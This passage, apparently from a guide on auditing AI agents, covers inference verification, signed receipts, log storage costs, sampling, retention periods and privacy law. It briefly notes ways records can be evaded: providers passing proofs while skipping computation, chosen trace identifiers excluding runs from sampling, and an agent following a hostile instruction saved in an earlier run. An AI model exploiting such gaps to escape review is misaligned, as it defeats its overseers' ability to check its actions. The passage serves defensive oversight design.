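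In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker agree on the random seed. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished text and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match, and rounding accounts for the rest. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished honest output from the output of a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest comparison runs came from a mix of hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature in one of the three models.

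A refund request may be only a few dozen tokens long, so the method is better at showing that a provider has been serving the wrong model than at showing which model wrote a particular request. Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which revealed 4-bit compression after two tokens. But a provider can compute such a fingerprint for any text, including text the model never generated.

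Both methods require a copy of the weights, which customers of closed models don't have. These customers can still test the text a model produces, with mixed results. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier detected 4-bit compression perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version.

In Song's approach, the provider publishes a commitment to its hidden weights and then proves that each response is consistent with it. In calibration tests, no honest computation failed among about 3.8 million checked items. But at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times the resources. One proof for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the setting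 used, a response that exceeds the limit has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its security claims need outside review.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) shortens proving time by proving only part of the computation. For the small model TinyLlama, proving two fixed chunks and five random ones took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 for all 47. If a provider had altered one of the 45 chunks that are not fixed, the five random samples would include it only 11% of the time. For now, spot checks on models with public weights are the most practical option.

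### The refund dispute

Suppose the document tool did misread the slip, so the agent asked for 2,400 dollars. The shop wants 2,160 dollars back, so it edits its log to show a request for 240 dollars and blames the payment service. When asked to return the money, the customer claims to have sent back all ten chairs.

| Party | What it can show without receipts | What receipts add |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Its own log, which it could have edited | The payment service's signature on the payment; the customer's signature on a slip for one chair |
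| Payment service | Its own log, which it could have edited | The shop's signature on a request for 2,400 dollars |
| Customer | A bank statement showing the amount received | The shop's signature on a note saying how many chairs arrived |

Without receipts, an arbitrator has two conflicting logs of the request and no way to choose between them. The bank statement establishes how much the customer received, because the bank has no stake in the dispute, but it doesn't show how much the shop requested.

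The payment service can defend itself by producing the signed request for 2,400 dollars and having the arbitrator check the signature. The shop might deny any connection to the agent's key, so the service should also keep a document in which the shop authorised that key, much as an AP2 customer signs the agent's public key.

A Sello receipt would help the arbitrator too, even though it contains only a hash of the request. If the rest of the request is known, the arbitrator can compute the hash with 240 dollars filled in, then with 2,400, and see which one matches. But the customer can't read the receipt, and the shop, which has to decrypt it for the arbitrator, has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

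If the payment service had made the mistake, the shop could use the same documents to defend itself. The service would have signed both a hash matching a request for 240 dollars and a response confirming a payment of 2,400.

Proving how many chairs a customer returned depends on somebody having counted them. If the shop gives each customer a signed note when goods arrive, a customer who returned ten chairs can produce a note for ten. If the shop claims it received only one, its own copy of a note for one chair is weaker evidence, since the shop could have written it later. The customer's signature on the original slip, or a courier's record of collecting one parcel, would be stronger.

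With these receipts, the shop can show that it overpaid by 2,160 dollars, though whether the customer must repay it is a legal question. The shop still needs its own internal records to find out why its agent asked for the wrong amount, because none of the outside parties saw the document tool change the quantity from one chair to ten.

### Missing receipts, collusion and lost keys

The most common problem now is that the service issues no receipt. Figuera sees no reason for services to adopt Sello yet, and suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment networks could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. Agent vendors have a clearer motive to offer verifiable records of their own. Brian Kuan of Halo-record told Help Net Security that such records help vendors close deals, but said most of Halo-record's adopters so far were engineers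 and security researchers trying it out. Until services sign receipts, a shop can fetch the payment service's record of each transaction soon after it happens and send a hash of it to a witness, which would at least establish what the shop held on that date.

A service that does issue receipts may decline to sign an inconvenient one. Under Sello, the service acts first and signs afterwards. If it paid 2,400 dollars by mistake and noticed in time, it could withhold the receipt. Changing the order doesn't solve this, because someone always has to sign last, and that party may already have what it wanted. The shop can reduce this risk by asking for two signatures. The agent sends a hash of its request, waits for the service to sign it, and then sends the request itself. The service can still withhold the result, but it can no longer deny having received the request.

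AP2 requires a signed answer even when a merchant rejects a mandate. It also forbids an agent from presenting another set of advance permissions until it has a signed rejection of the last one, which stops the agent from using the same permission twice. But the protocol can't force a merchant to reply, so an agent that follows this rule could be stuck if the merchant never answers.

Receipts also fail if the signer colludes with the agent's operator. For example, a vendor and a dishonest supplier could produce a valid receipt for work that never happened. Figuera proposes comparing records from several services, since a genuine purchase should also leave a record at the bank and the courier. This heuristic makes fraud harder but doesn't rule it out. A dishonest service can also re-sign an old event with a new timestamp, and Sello's rule for removing duplicates catches only copies timestamped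 in the same second.

If the shop loses its private key, it can never again read the receipts encrypted to it, and Sello cannot recover them. If a thief takes a service's signing key, false receipts look genuine until the service revokes the key, and those that the log accepted before the revocation time remain valid. A dishonest service could also disown one of its own receipts by claiming that a thief signed it. If a log operator's key is stolen, the IETF document allows the operator to return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Honest parties who had registered statements since the theft may then have to register them again.

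Some actions involve no other party that could sign a receipt. When the disk-space agent deletes a folder on the company's server, no outside service receives a request. An owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or did something that involved no outside service. Figuera suggests that designated services could send the owner a signed message every few seconds, so that an interruption would arouse suspicion, but has not built this and notes that the operator could block the messages. Even an unbroken series of messages would not show whether the agent had deleted the folder. For local actions, the owner has to rely on the server's logs or on a recorder outside the agent's control.

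## How much to store and for how long

Logs and receipts help a reviewer only if they still exist when the reviewer needs them. Storage costs money, and most systems delete old records automatically, so an operator has to decide how much of each run to keep and for how long. Estimating the volume first helps, because two ways of recording the same runs can differ in size by a factor of a hundred.

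### The volume of an agent's records

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs a day. Each run has 200 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text (such as a tool result and the model's reply), and a token takes up about 4 bytes. If the harness stores each piece of text once, a day's records come to

10,000 × 200 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB

Over 183 days, or about six months, that is roughly 1.5 TB, which fits on a portable hard drive.

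The harness sends the model the whole context again at every step. A developer who logs each request exactly as the harness sends it will store the text from the first step 200 times, the text from the second step 199 times, and so on. If each step adds *k* tokens, the request at step *i* contains *i* × *k* tokens, and the log of a run with *n* steps contains

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2

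tokens. With *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 200, that is 20.1 million tokens for a run that produced only 200,000 tokens of new text. The company would store 804 GB a day, or 147 TB over 183 days. The second method takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as the first, so the gap widens as runs get longer. Doubling the length of a run to 400 steps doubles the new text but almost quadruples the log of full contexts.

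Real deployments will differ, partly because many harnesses shorten the context when it gets too long. A cap of 100,000 tokens would reduce the larger figure to about 602 GB a day. Times, identifiers and hashes would add about 1 GB a day for 2 million steps, at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder. Images make the biggest difference. If an agent works by looking at a screen and the harness saves a 200 KB screenshot at every step, the screenshots take up 400 GB a day, 50 times as much as the text.

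The costs below are based on assumed prices of 2.3 cents per GB per month for ordinary cloud storage and 50 cents per GB to load records into a searchable log service. Both are close to Amazon's 2025 list prices for the eastern United States.

| | New text only | Full context at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per day | 8 GB | 804 GB |
| Volume held after 183 days | 1.5 TB | 147 TB |
| Storage per month at that volume | 34 dollars | 3,400 dollars |
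| Indexing per month | 120 dollars | 12,100 dollars |

Indexing costs more than storage in both columns. A company can spend less on indexing by including only the fields people search by, such as times, identifiers and amounts, and leaving the full text in ordinary storage.

Both totals are small compared with the cost of running the agents, which send the model 201 billion tokens a day. Even at an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, a discounted rate for text the provider has recently processed, the company would pay about 20,100 dollars a day for input alone. Storing and indexing the new text costs about 5 dollars a day, and doing the same for the full contexts would cost about 515 dollars. Cost is therefore a weak reason to discard the text of an agent's runs, though it may be a good reason to discard screenshots.

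### Storing less without losing evidence

A log of full contexts does have one advantage, which is that it shows exactly what the harness sent at each step, including the effect of any trimming or reordering. An operator can preserve the same information in much less space by storing differences and hashes:

1. When a piece of text first appears, the harness stores it under its hash.
2. At each step, the harness records only which pieces it added to the context, removed or moved.
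3. It also records a hash of the complete context.
4. A reviewer who wants to see the context at step 140 applies the first 140 sets of changes in order, then checks the result against the hash for that step.

Listing the hashes of all the pieces at every step would be simpler, but that list also grows with each step. A run would need 20,100 hashes of 32 bytes each, and the lists would take up 6.4 GB a day, almost as much as the text. Recording one new piece and one hash of the whole context takes 64 bytes a step, or 128 MB a day. But if an entry is lost, the reviewer can't reliably rebuild later steps. Adding a complete list every 50 steps limits how many steps are affected and takes another 160 MB a day.

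Full contexts can also exceed the size limits of a log format. The first version of Sharif's format advises against records larger than 64 KB and requires checking software to reject any above 256 KB. In the invented deployment, a record containing the full context would exceed the first limit at step 17 and the second around step 65. Sharif's records stay small because they hold only hashes of the content.

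Compression reduces the volume further without losing any data. A compression program replaces each repeated passage with a short pointer to an earlier copy. This often reduces ordinary text to about a quarter of its size, which would bring 8 GB down to 2 GB. Full contexts repeat so much text that they should shrink far more, but only if the program searches back far enough to find the earlier copy. The widely used program gzip searches back only 32 KB. After about eight steps the context is longer than that, so gzip can no longer find the copy from the previous step.

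The operator should compress records before encrypting them, because encryption hides the repetition that compression relies on. The hashes should cover the uncompressed text, since a different version of the compression program may produce different bytes from the same input.

Older records can move to cheaper storage. Archive services charge around a tenth of a cent per GB per month, but retrieving a file may take hours. If the company kept all its new text for seven years, it would hold about 20 TB, which would cost $470 a month in ordinary storage and $20 in an archive. A small index of runs, times and amounts can stay in faster storage so that a reviewer knows which files to retrieve.

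### Sampling

Sampling reduces the volume of stored data by discarding whole traces. The system can decide whether to keep a trace as soon as it begins (head sampling) or wait until the outcome is known (tail sampling).

Google's internal tracing system, Dapper, made head sampling well known. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) explain in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that its first production version kept one trace in 1,024 on average. The first component to handle a request decided whether to keep the trace, and passed that decision on with the trace identifier so that the other components would follow it. Without that coordination, few traces would be complete. If four services each kept 10% of their spans independently, only one trace in 10,000 would have spans from all four.

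Google's engineers mainly wanted to know why services were slow. They reasoned that any notable pattern in a very busy service will occur thousands of times, so even a small sample will include it. They acknowledged that sampling a quieter service at the same rate could miss important events, and they later developed sampling that adjusts to the amount of traffic.

The same reasoning applies to the company with 10,000 runs a day when it is measuring performance. A 1% sample gives it about 3,000 runs a month. If 20% of all runs are slow, the standard error of its estimate of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 3,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a new release has made the agents noticeably slower, and storing the other 297,000 runs would add little.

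If a company keeps records of a random 1% of runs, there is a 99% chance that it has discarded the record of the run behind a particular customer's complaint about a refund. If the same fault affected *m* runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ᵐ. This is about 5% for five runs and reaches 95% only at 299 runs. An incident that spans several runs is even harder to reconstruct, because the sample must include all of them. If an agent saves a hostile instruction to a file in one run and follows it in another, the chance that the sample includes both is one in 10,000.

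Sampling adds another possible explanation for a missing record. It can also help someone avoid detection. If the system uses only the trace identifier to decide which runs to keep, a person who knows the rule and can choose the identifier can pick one that excludes the run.

Tail sampling is more likely to keep the traces of incidents. A collector holds all the spans of a trace until it ends, then applies rules such as keeping every error, every refusal and every payment above 200 dollars, plus 1% of everything else. Every component still has to produce and send its records, so tail sampling saves only long-term storage. The operator also has to set how long the collector waits. If a member of staff takes two days to approve a payment and the collector waits ten minutes, it will apply its rules before the payment is made.

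Even a collector that waits for a trace to end can only select for problems that are visible by then. In the refund case, every call returned "ok", so a rule to keep errors would have discarded the run before the accountant noticed the mistake a week later. A rule to keep payments above 200 dollars would have saved it, but somebody would have had to think of large payments in advance. The email that disclosed a customer's information would have looked like any other successful email.

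At 8 GB a day, the company doesn't need to take this risk with text. It can sample its timing data and keep every action, approval and message. If it has to sample screenshots, it should record the sampling rule and rate in force at the time, so a reviewer can tell whether a missing screenshot is suspicious.

### Matching the period to late discovery

A retention period has to be longer than the time between an event and the moment somebody asks about it. That delay depends on how the problem comes to light. For the furniture shop, plausible delays might be:

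| How the problem comes to light | Possible delay |
|---|---|
| The accountant's weekly check | Up to 7 days |
| A customer reads a bank statement | 1 to 2 months |
| A customer disputes a card payment | About 4 months |
| The annual audit | Up to 18 months |
| A lawsuit | Several years |

AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Separate periods save money, but the operator has to classify each record before anyone knows which ones an investigation will need. The document tool's output, "10 chairs", looks like debugging data. If the shop deleted it after 14 days, it would be available for the accountant's check but not for the card dispute, and the remaining payment record wouldn't explain the error. Judging by the earlier prices, cost rarely justifies keeping text for such a short time, though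 the limits on keeping personal data may.

Past incidents can be a misleading guide to how long to keep records. A shop that deletes its records after 30 days can investigate only the problems people report within 30 days, so 30 days will look like enough when it reviews its files. It should also count the complaints that arrived too late to investigate.

The records needed to reconstruct one incident may be kept for different lengths of time. If a shop's harness keeps its logs for two years but the payment service keeps its own for only 90 days, a reviewer who examines a transaction four months later will have only the shop's records of it. The shop should find out how long each supplier keeps its records and copy the important ones before they expire.

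Some supporting material must last as long as the records, including each version of the agent's instructions and the public keys needed to check signatures. When the oldest part of a hash chain expires, the operator should keep the hash of the last deleted record, because the reviewer needs it to check the first surviving one. The operator should also log each scheduled deletion. A reviewer who finds fewer records than the witness counted can then check whether the missing ones were due to expire.

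### The Alaska Airlines cockpit recording

Three retention periods proved too short in an accident in January 2024. A door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, broke away from an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft's voice recorder kept the last two hours of cockpit sound and recorded over anything older.

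The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the plug separated at about 17:12, but the surviving audio begins at 18:31, more than an hour after the aircraft landed. The airline's manual told crews to stop the cockpit voice recorder after an accident by pulling its circuit breaker. The pilots did not, and the recorder had overwritten the whole flight by the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft.

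The investigators found the main cause despite the loss. They could tell from the damaged parts that four bolts had been missing before the flight. But they could not determine whether anything besides noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone. The answer would have helped them decide whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training.

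Other recorders on the aircraft kept data for longer. The flight data recorder had to store at least 25 hours of measurements and held about 68. Another recorder, which the regulations did not require, held data from the accident flight and the eight flights before it. Boeing's engineers used those data to estimate the forces on the plug and study how it could have stayed in place for many flights while gradually moving upwards. A recording of only the last flight would have been much less useful for studying a fault that developed this slowly.

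The second period was 30 days. UPI (2024) reports that Boeing kept its factory security footage for only that long, so investigators could not see the work on the door plug. The footage must have expired before the plug came off, because the aircraft was already in service with Alaska Airlines by 10 November, eight weeks before the accident. It might have helped identify who opened the plug during production, which investigators could not establish from interviews. A longer retention period could have saved the footage, but it would not have helped with the written record that Boeing's rules required when workers opened the plug, because nobody created one.

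The third period was the five years for which the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), typically kept its enforcement records. Problems with Boeing's procedure for removing parts went back at least ten years. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's systems were poorly suited to identifying such recurring problems, and recommended that the FAA keep the older records and give inspectors access to them. A regulator may need a decade of inspection records to find a pattern, even though hours of data may be enough to investigate a single flight.

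The rules on voice recorders have since changed, through a process that began before the accident. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada crew in San Francisco mistook an occupied taxiway for their runway and the recorder overwrote the evidence. The FAA proposed the change in December 2023, a month before the Alaska Airlines accident. Congress made it law in May 2024. Airliners built after 16 May 2025 must have the longer recorders, and airlines have until May 2030 to fit them to existing aircraft.

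The FAA's final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft, with later deadlines. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about 5,209 dollars more than a two-hour one, and sometimes almost the same. By mid-2025, the NTSB had listed more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Recorders could store more than two hours of audio long before the two-hour minimum ended.

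A 25-hour recorder would have preserved the sound from the Alaska Airlines flight, because the one on board apparently stopped a little over three hours after the plug separated. Even 25 hours won't always be enough, because an aircraft that stays in service can overwrite that much sound within days, and in three of the cases on the NTSB's list investigators learned of the event late. The NTSB therefore also recommended that airlines instruct ground staff as well as pilots on how to preserve recordings. By then Alaska Airlines had also given the task to its dispatchers and maintenance controllers, a change the NTSB thought would probably have saved the recording had it been in place.

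An operator of AI agents needs a way to suspend the deletion of relevant records when a customer complains or an alarm sounds, and to keep them until the inquiry ends. Lawyers call this a hold. It should cover the run under inquiry, the versions and settings in force at the time, and any other runs that shared its files. The operator also has to ask outside services to preserve their records, because its own hold doesn't cover them. If opening a complaint automatically places a hold on the run it concerns, preserving the evidence doesn't depend on an employee remembering to do it.

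### Legal minimum periods

The law sets different periods for different kinds of record. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, brokers must keep their main ledgers for at least six years, and records of customers' orders and business messages for at least three. All of these must be easily accessible for the first two years. The rule used to require write-once storage for electronic records, but since 2023 brokers have also been allowed to use a system that logs every change and can recreate the original. The periods don't depend on what produced the record, so a broker that let an AI agent take orders would have to keep the order records for at least three years.

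The EU's AI Act sets a much shorter minimum for systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It divides the duty among three provisions:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.
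- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, the deployer must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

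Six months is therefore a minimum and may be too short for some uses. An employer might need a year of hiring decisions to notice that its system rejects older applicants more often. If it deletes each log after six months, it will have only half of that evidence. Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an employer that rents a system should specify in the contract which records it will receive. The furniture shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, in which case these articles would not require the shop to keep anything.

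These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys. Older guidance may still give August 2026, the date in Sharif's first version.

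The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, as the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledge. Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and describes common logging capabilities for AI systems, while prEN 18229-1 is European and written to support the AI Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that neither was finished, although the international text had reached its final draft and the European text had gone out for comment.

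The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relies on the international text for some of its requirements. It has a clause on storage and retention, and others on the events a provider should log to help people analyse hazards, detect substantial changes and monitor a system after sale. According to its cover, the text may change without notice and nobody should refer to it as a European standard, so a supplier that claims in 2026 to comply with it is claiming only that its product follows a draft.

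## Privacy and confidentiality limits

Minimum retention periods require an organisation to keep certain records, but other laws limit what it may keep about people. Agents make this conflict harder to manage because a full transcript contains a copy of everything the agent read.

### What a full record exposes

In the refund case, the stored context includes the customer's name, address and order as well as the scanned slip. The email agent's context includes details of a customer who may not know that an agent was involved. Companies usually keep such information in separate systems, each with its own access rules. A transcript store gathers it in one place. An engineer allowed to read transcripts to fix timeouts can also read the payroll if an agent has opened it.

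Passwords and keys get into logs in the same way. An agent that opens a configuration file to find a server's address may also retrieve the password, and the harness will log both. AWS lists credentials in agents' reasoning logs as a common mistake. Ordinary software has the same problem. In 2018, Twitter advised its 330 million users to change their passwords after finding that it had been writing them unmasked to an internal log.

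Detailed logs are worth stealing. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Logs can also reveal business secrets. A coding agent's transcripts may contain much of a company's source code, and a purchasing agent's may show what each supplier charges.

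People who are entitled to read a log can misuse it. The shop records approval times for its reviewers, but a manager could use those times to rank returns desk staff by speed. An office assistant's log may include an employee's questions about sick leave or joining a union. Employees who expect their manager to read it may move to a private account, which would leave the company with no record of that work.

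### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to records about identifiable people. It covers the customer's order and also staff member 12's approval, because the shop can look up who has that number. Four of its rules matter most for logs:

- **Purpose limitation.** The shop must state why it collects data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If it times approvals to investigate errors, it would struggle to justify using the times to rank staff.
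- **Data minimisation.** The shop may collect only what that purpose needs. It needs the order to check a refund, but probably not the customer's date of birth.
- **Storage limitation.** It may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. "It might be useful one day" doesn't give a reviewer any date on which to delete.
- **Erasure.** A person can require deletion in certain circumstances, for example when the shop no longer needs the data.

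An organisation needs a legal ground for keeping a log. This may be a legal obligation, such as the AI Act's minimum retention periods, or a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, which the organisation has to weigh against the interests of the people in the records. Consent is usually a poor basis for an audit trail, because people can withdraw it and employees are seldom free to refuse.

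The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so a customer in a dispute with a shop can't make the shop delete the evidence. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people can also require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim of their own.

### Pankki S and the right to know who looked

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Pankki S* (2023) that a log of who opened a person's data is partly a record about that person. J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, learned in 2014 that colleagues had opened his customer data several times in November and December 2013. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply and after the bank had dismissed him, he asked it who had opened the data, when and why.

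The bank explained that its internal auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest because a debtor of one of J.M.'s clients shared J.M.'s surname. It refused to name the employees. Finland's data protection authority supported the refusal, reasoning that the log data concerned the employees, not him.

The court disagreed about the dates and purposes of the consultations. J.M. was entitled to know both because consulting someone's data counts as processing it. The court added that a log shows how often and how intensively staff consulted the data, which helps a person judge whether the stated purpose was the real one. The right covered consultations from 2013 because he made his request after the GDPR took effect.

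Employees' names are treated differently because they are also the employees' personal data. According to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the right of access for data subjects*, the court ruled that people have no general right to know the identity of employees who acted on their employer's instructions. It allowed an exception where someone can't effectively exercise their rights without the names, provided that the organisation takes the employees' rights into account. The ruling changed practice in Denmark, where the data protection authority had previously treated logs as a security measure outside the right of access, according to Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*.

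The case concerned human readers, but the reasoning seems to extend to agents. When the refund agent opens an order, it processes the customer's data, so the customer could ask for the date and purpose. The thin log from the refund case would supply only the date. The harness can record the purpose by attaching the return request number to each lookup. The customer may also be entitled to the name of an outside model provider, because the court has held that people can learn the specific recipients of their data.

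### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

A tamper-evident log reveals any deletion, and a write-once store prevents it, so both seem incompatible with a right to erasure. Builders can avoid most of the conflict if they plan for it before writing the first record.

The simplest method is to keep the content in an ordinary database and log only the time, the type of action and a hash of the content. The hash chain covers only the log entries, so if a shop later deletes a scanned slip from the database, the chain still passes its check. A reviewer can tell that a document once existed, but nobody can read it any more.

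The hash can still reveal what the shop deleted, because anyone who can guess the content can hash each guess and look for a match. The refund agent could pay up to 5,000 dollars, so there are only 500,000 possible amounts in cents, and a laptop can try them all in under a second. There are fewer than ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds. In the refund dispute, an arbitrator used this technique to tell 240 dollars from 2,400, but a curious employee could also use it on records that the customer believes are gone. Figuera's receipts prevent strangers from doing this by encrypting the hashes of requests.

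A random value blocks the guessing. If *m* is the content and *s* is a fresh random number for each record, the log stores

c = H(s, m)

and the shop keeps *s* with the content. A reviewer who has both can check them against *c*. When the shop erases the content, it erases *s* too, and anyone who wants to test "240 dollars" must also guess *s*. With 128 random bits, trying every value at ten billion guesses a second would take about 10²¹ years. Using one secret value for the whole log is weaker, because the same phone number then always produces the same hash and anyone who holds the secret can test guesses.

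In 2014 European regulators' joint working party advised that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. It gave the example of a national identity number, which somebody could recover from its hash by hashing every possible number. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the working party, published a draft update in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), the test is whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable.

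Under this approach, a plain hash of the refund customer's phone number would probably be personal data for the shop, which can match it to its customer list. An outside witness that holds only the latest hash of the whole chain cannot usefully guess at the data behind it. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In 2025 guidelines on blockchains, the EDPB also advised organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles.

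Organisations can use encryption to erase content that is already in write-once storage or scattered across backups. The shop encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and keeps the keys somewhere it can delete them. When it destroys a customer's key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. This fails if somebody has backed up the key or exported the decrypted text to a spreadsheet. The shop also needs to decide in advance how to encrypt records that concern more than one person. The email agent's message concerns both its recipient and another customer, so if the shop encrypts the whole message with one person's key, erasing that person's data also destroys the other person's evidence.

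Destroying a key is also an easy way to destroy evidence. Staff member 12, who approved the 2,400 dollars, could submit an erasure request in the customer's name to get rid of the scanned slip showing that only one chair came back. The shop should therefore verify each request, check for a hold, and have a second person approve the destruction. The log should record the destruction and the ground for it.

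### Redacting by field

Some data should never reach the log. A reviewer needs to know which credential an agent used but doesn't need the secret itself, so the harness can log an identifier such as "token 55" instead. AWS recommends also removing personal data before anything is stored. It describes this as the only reliable stage at which to do so, because afterwards every use of the log raises a data protection concern.

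Redacting logs is sound for passwords but risky for personal data in general. If an agent is accused of disclosing a customer's address in an email, and a filter has replaced every name and address in the log with "[REDACTED]", the company can't tell whether the agent sent the recipient's own address or somebody else's. Filters also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name, such as "the dentist in the village who returned ten chairs". A consistent pseudonym preserves more of the evidence. If the log shows "customer 81" as both the recipient and the owner of the address, a reviewer can see that they match without learning who the customer is, and the company can keep the list of names elsewhere.

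A builder can also let people redact a record without losing the proof that the rest is genuine. The program hashes each field separately, with its own random value, and combines those hashes into the record's hash. A shop can then give its accountant the amount and the approval time but only the hash of the address. The accountant recomputes the record's hash to confirm that nobody altered the visible fields.

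### The preservation order in New York Times v. OpenAI

These techniques don't help if a court orders an organisation to keep what it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal policies.

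In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche" duty, citing its users' choices and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would take such steps without an order. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), dated 13 May, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

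The software developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered temporary chats and output sent to paying customers through the API, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI objected on 3 June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. It argued that the court had no evidence to justify such a broad order.

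The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after the preservation order. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the accounts were.

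The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed over which logs the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed handing over only the chats in that sample that a keyword search linked to the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). By that figure, about 2,000 would still be relevant. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers also wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented material and attributed it to them, which a search for their real articles could miss.

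Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that chats that didn't reproduce the publishers' articles could still bear on whether ChatGPT competes with them. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the evidence protected those interests sufficiently.

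The publishers returned to court in July 2026 to seek sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. In August, OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting those tools. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the proposed sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. The motion appears to be undecided. On 2 November, the main case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

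Each side had a reasonable complaint. Users had deleted chats expecting them to disappear, while the publishers could not find out what was in chats that OpenAI had destroyed. A random sample taken before deletion and stripped of names might have served both, since the parties eventually agreed on a sample. A sample of only the surviving chats could mislead if people were more likely to delete the relevant ones.

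### Zero-retention terms

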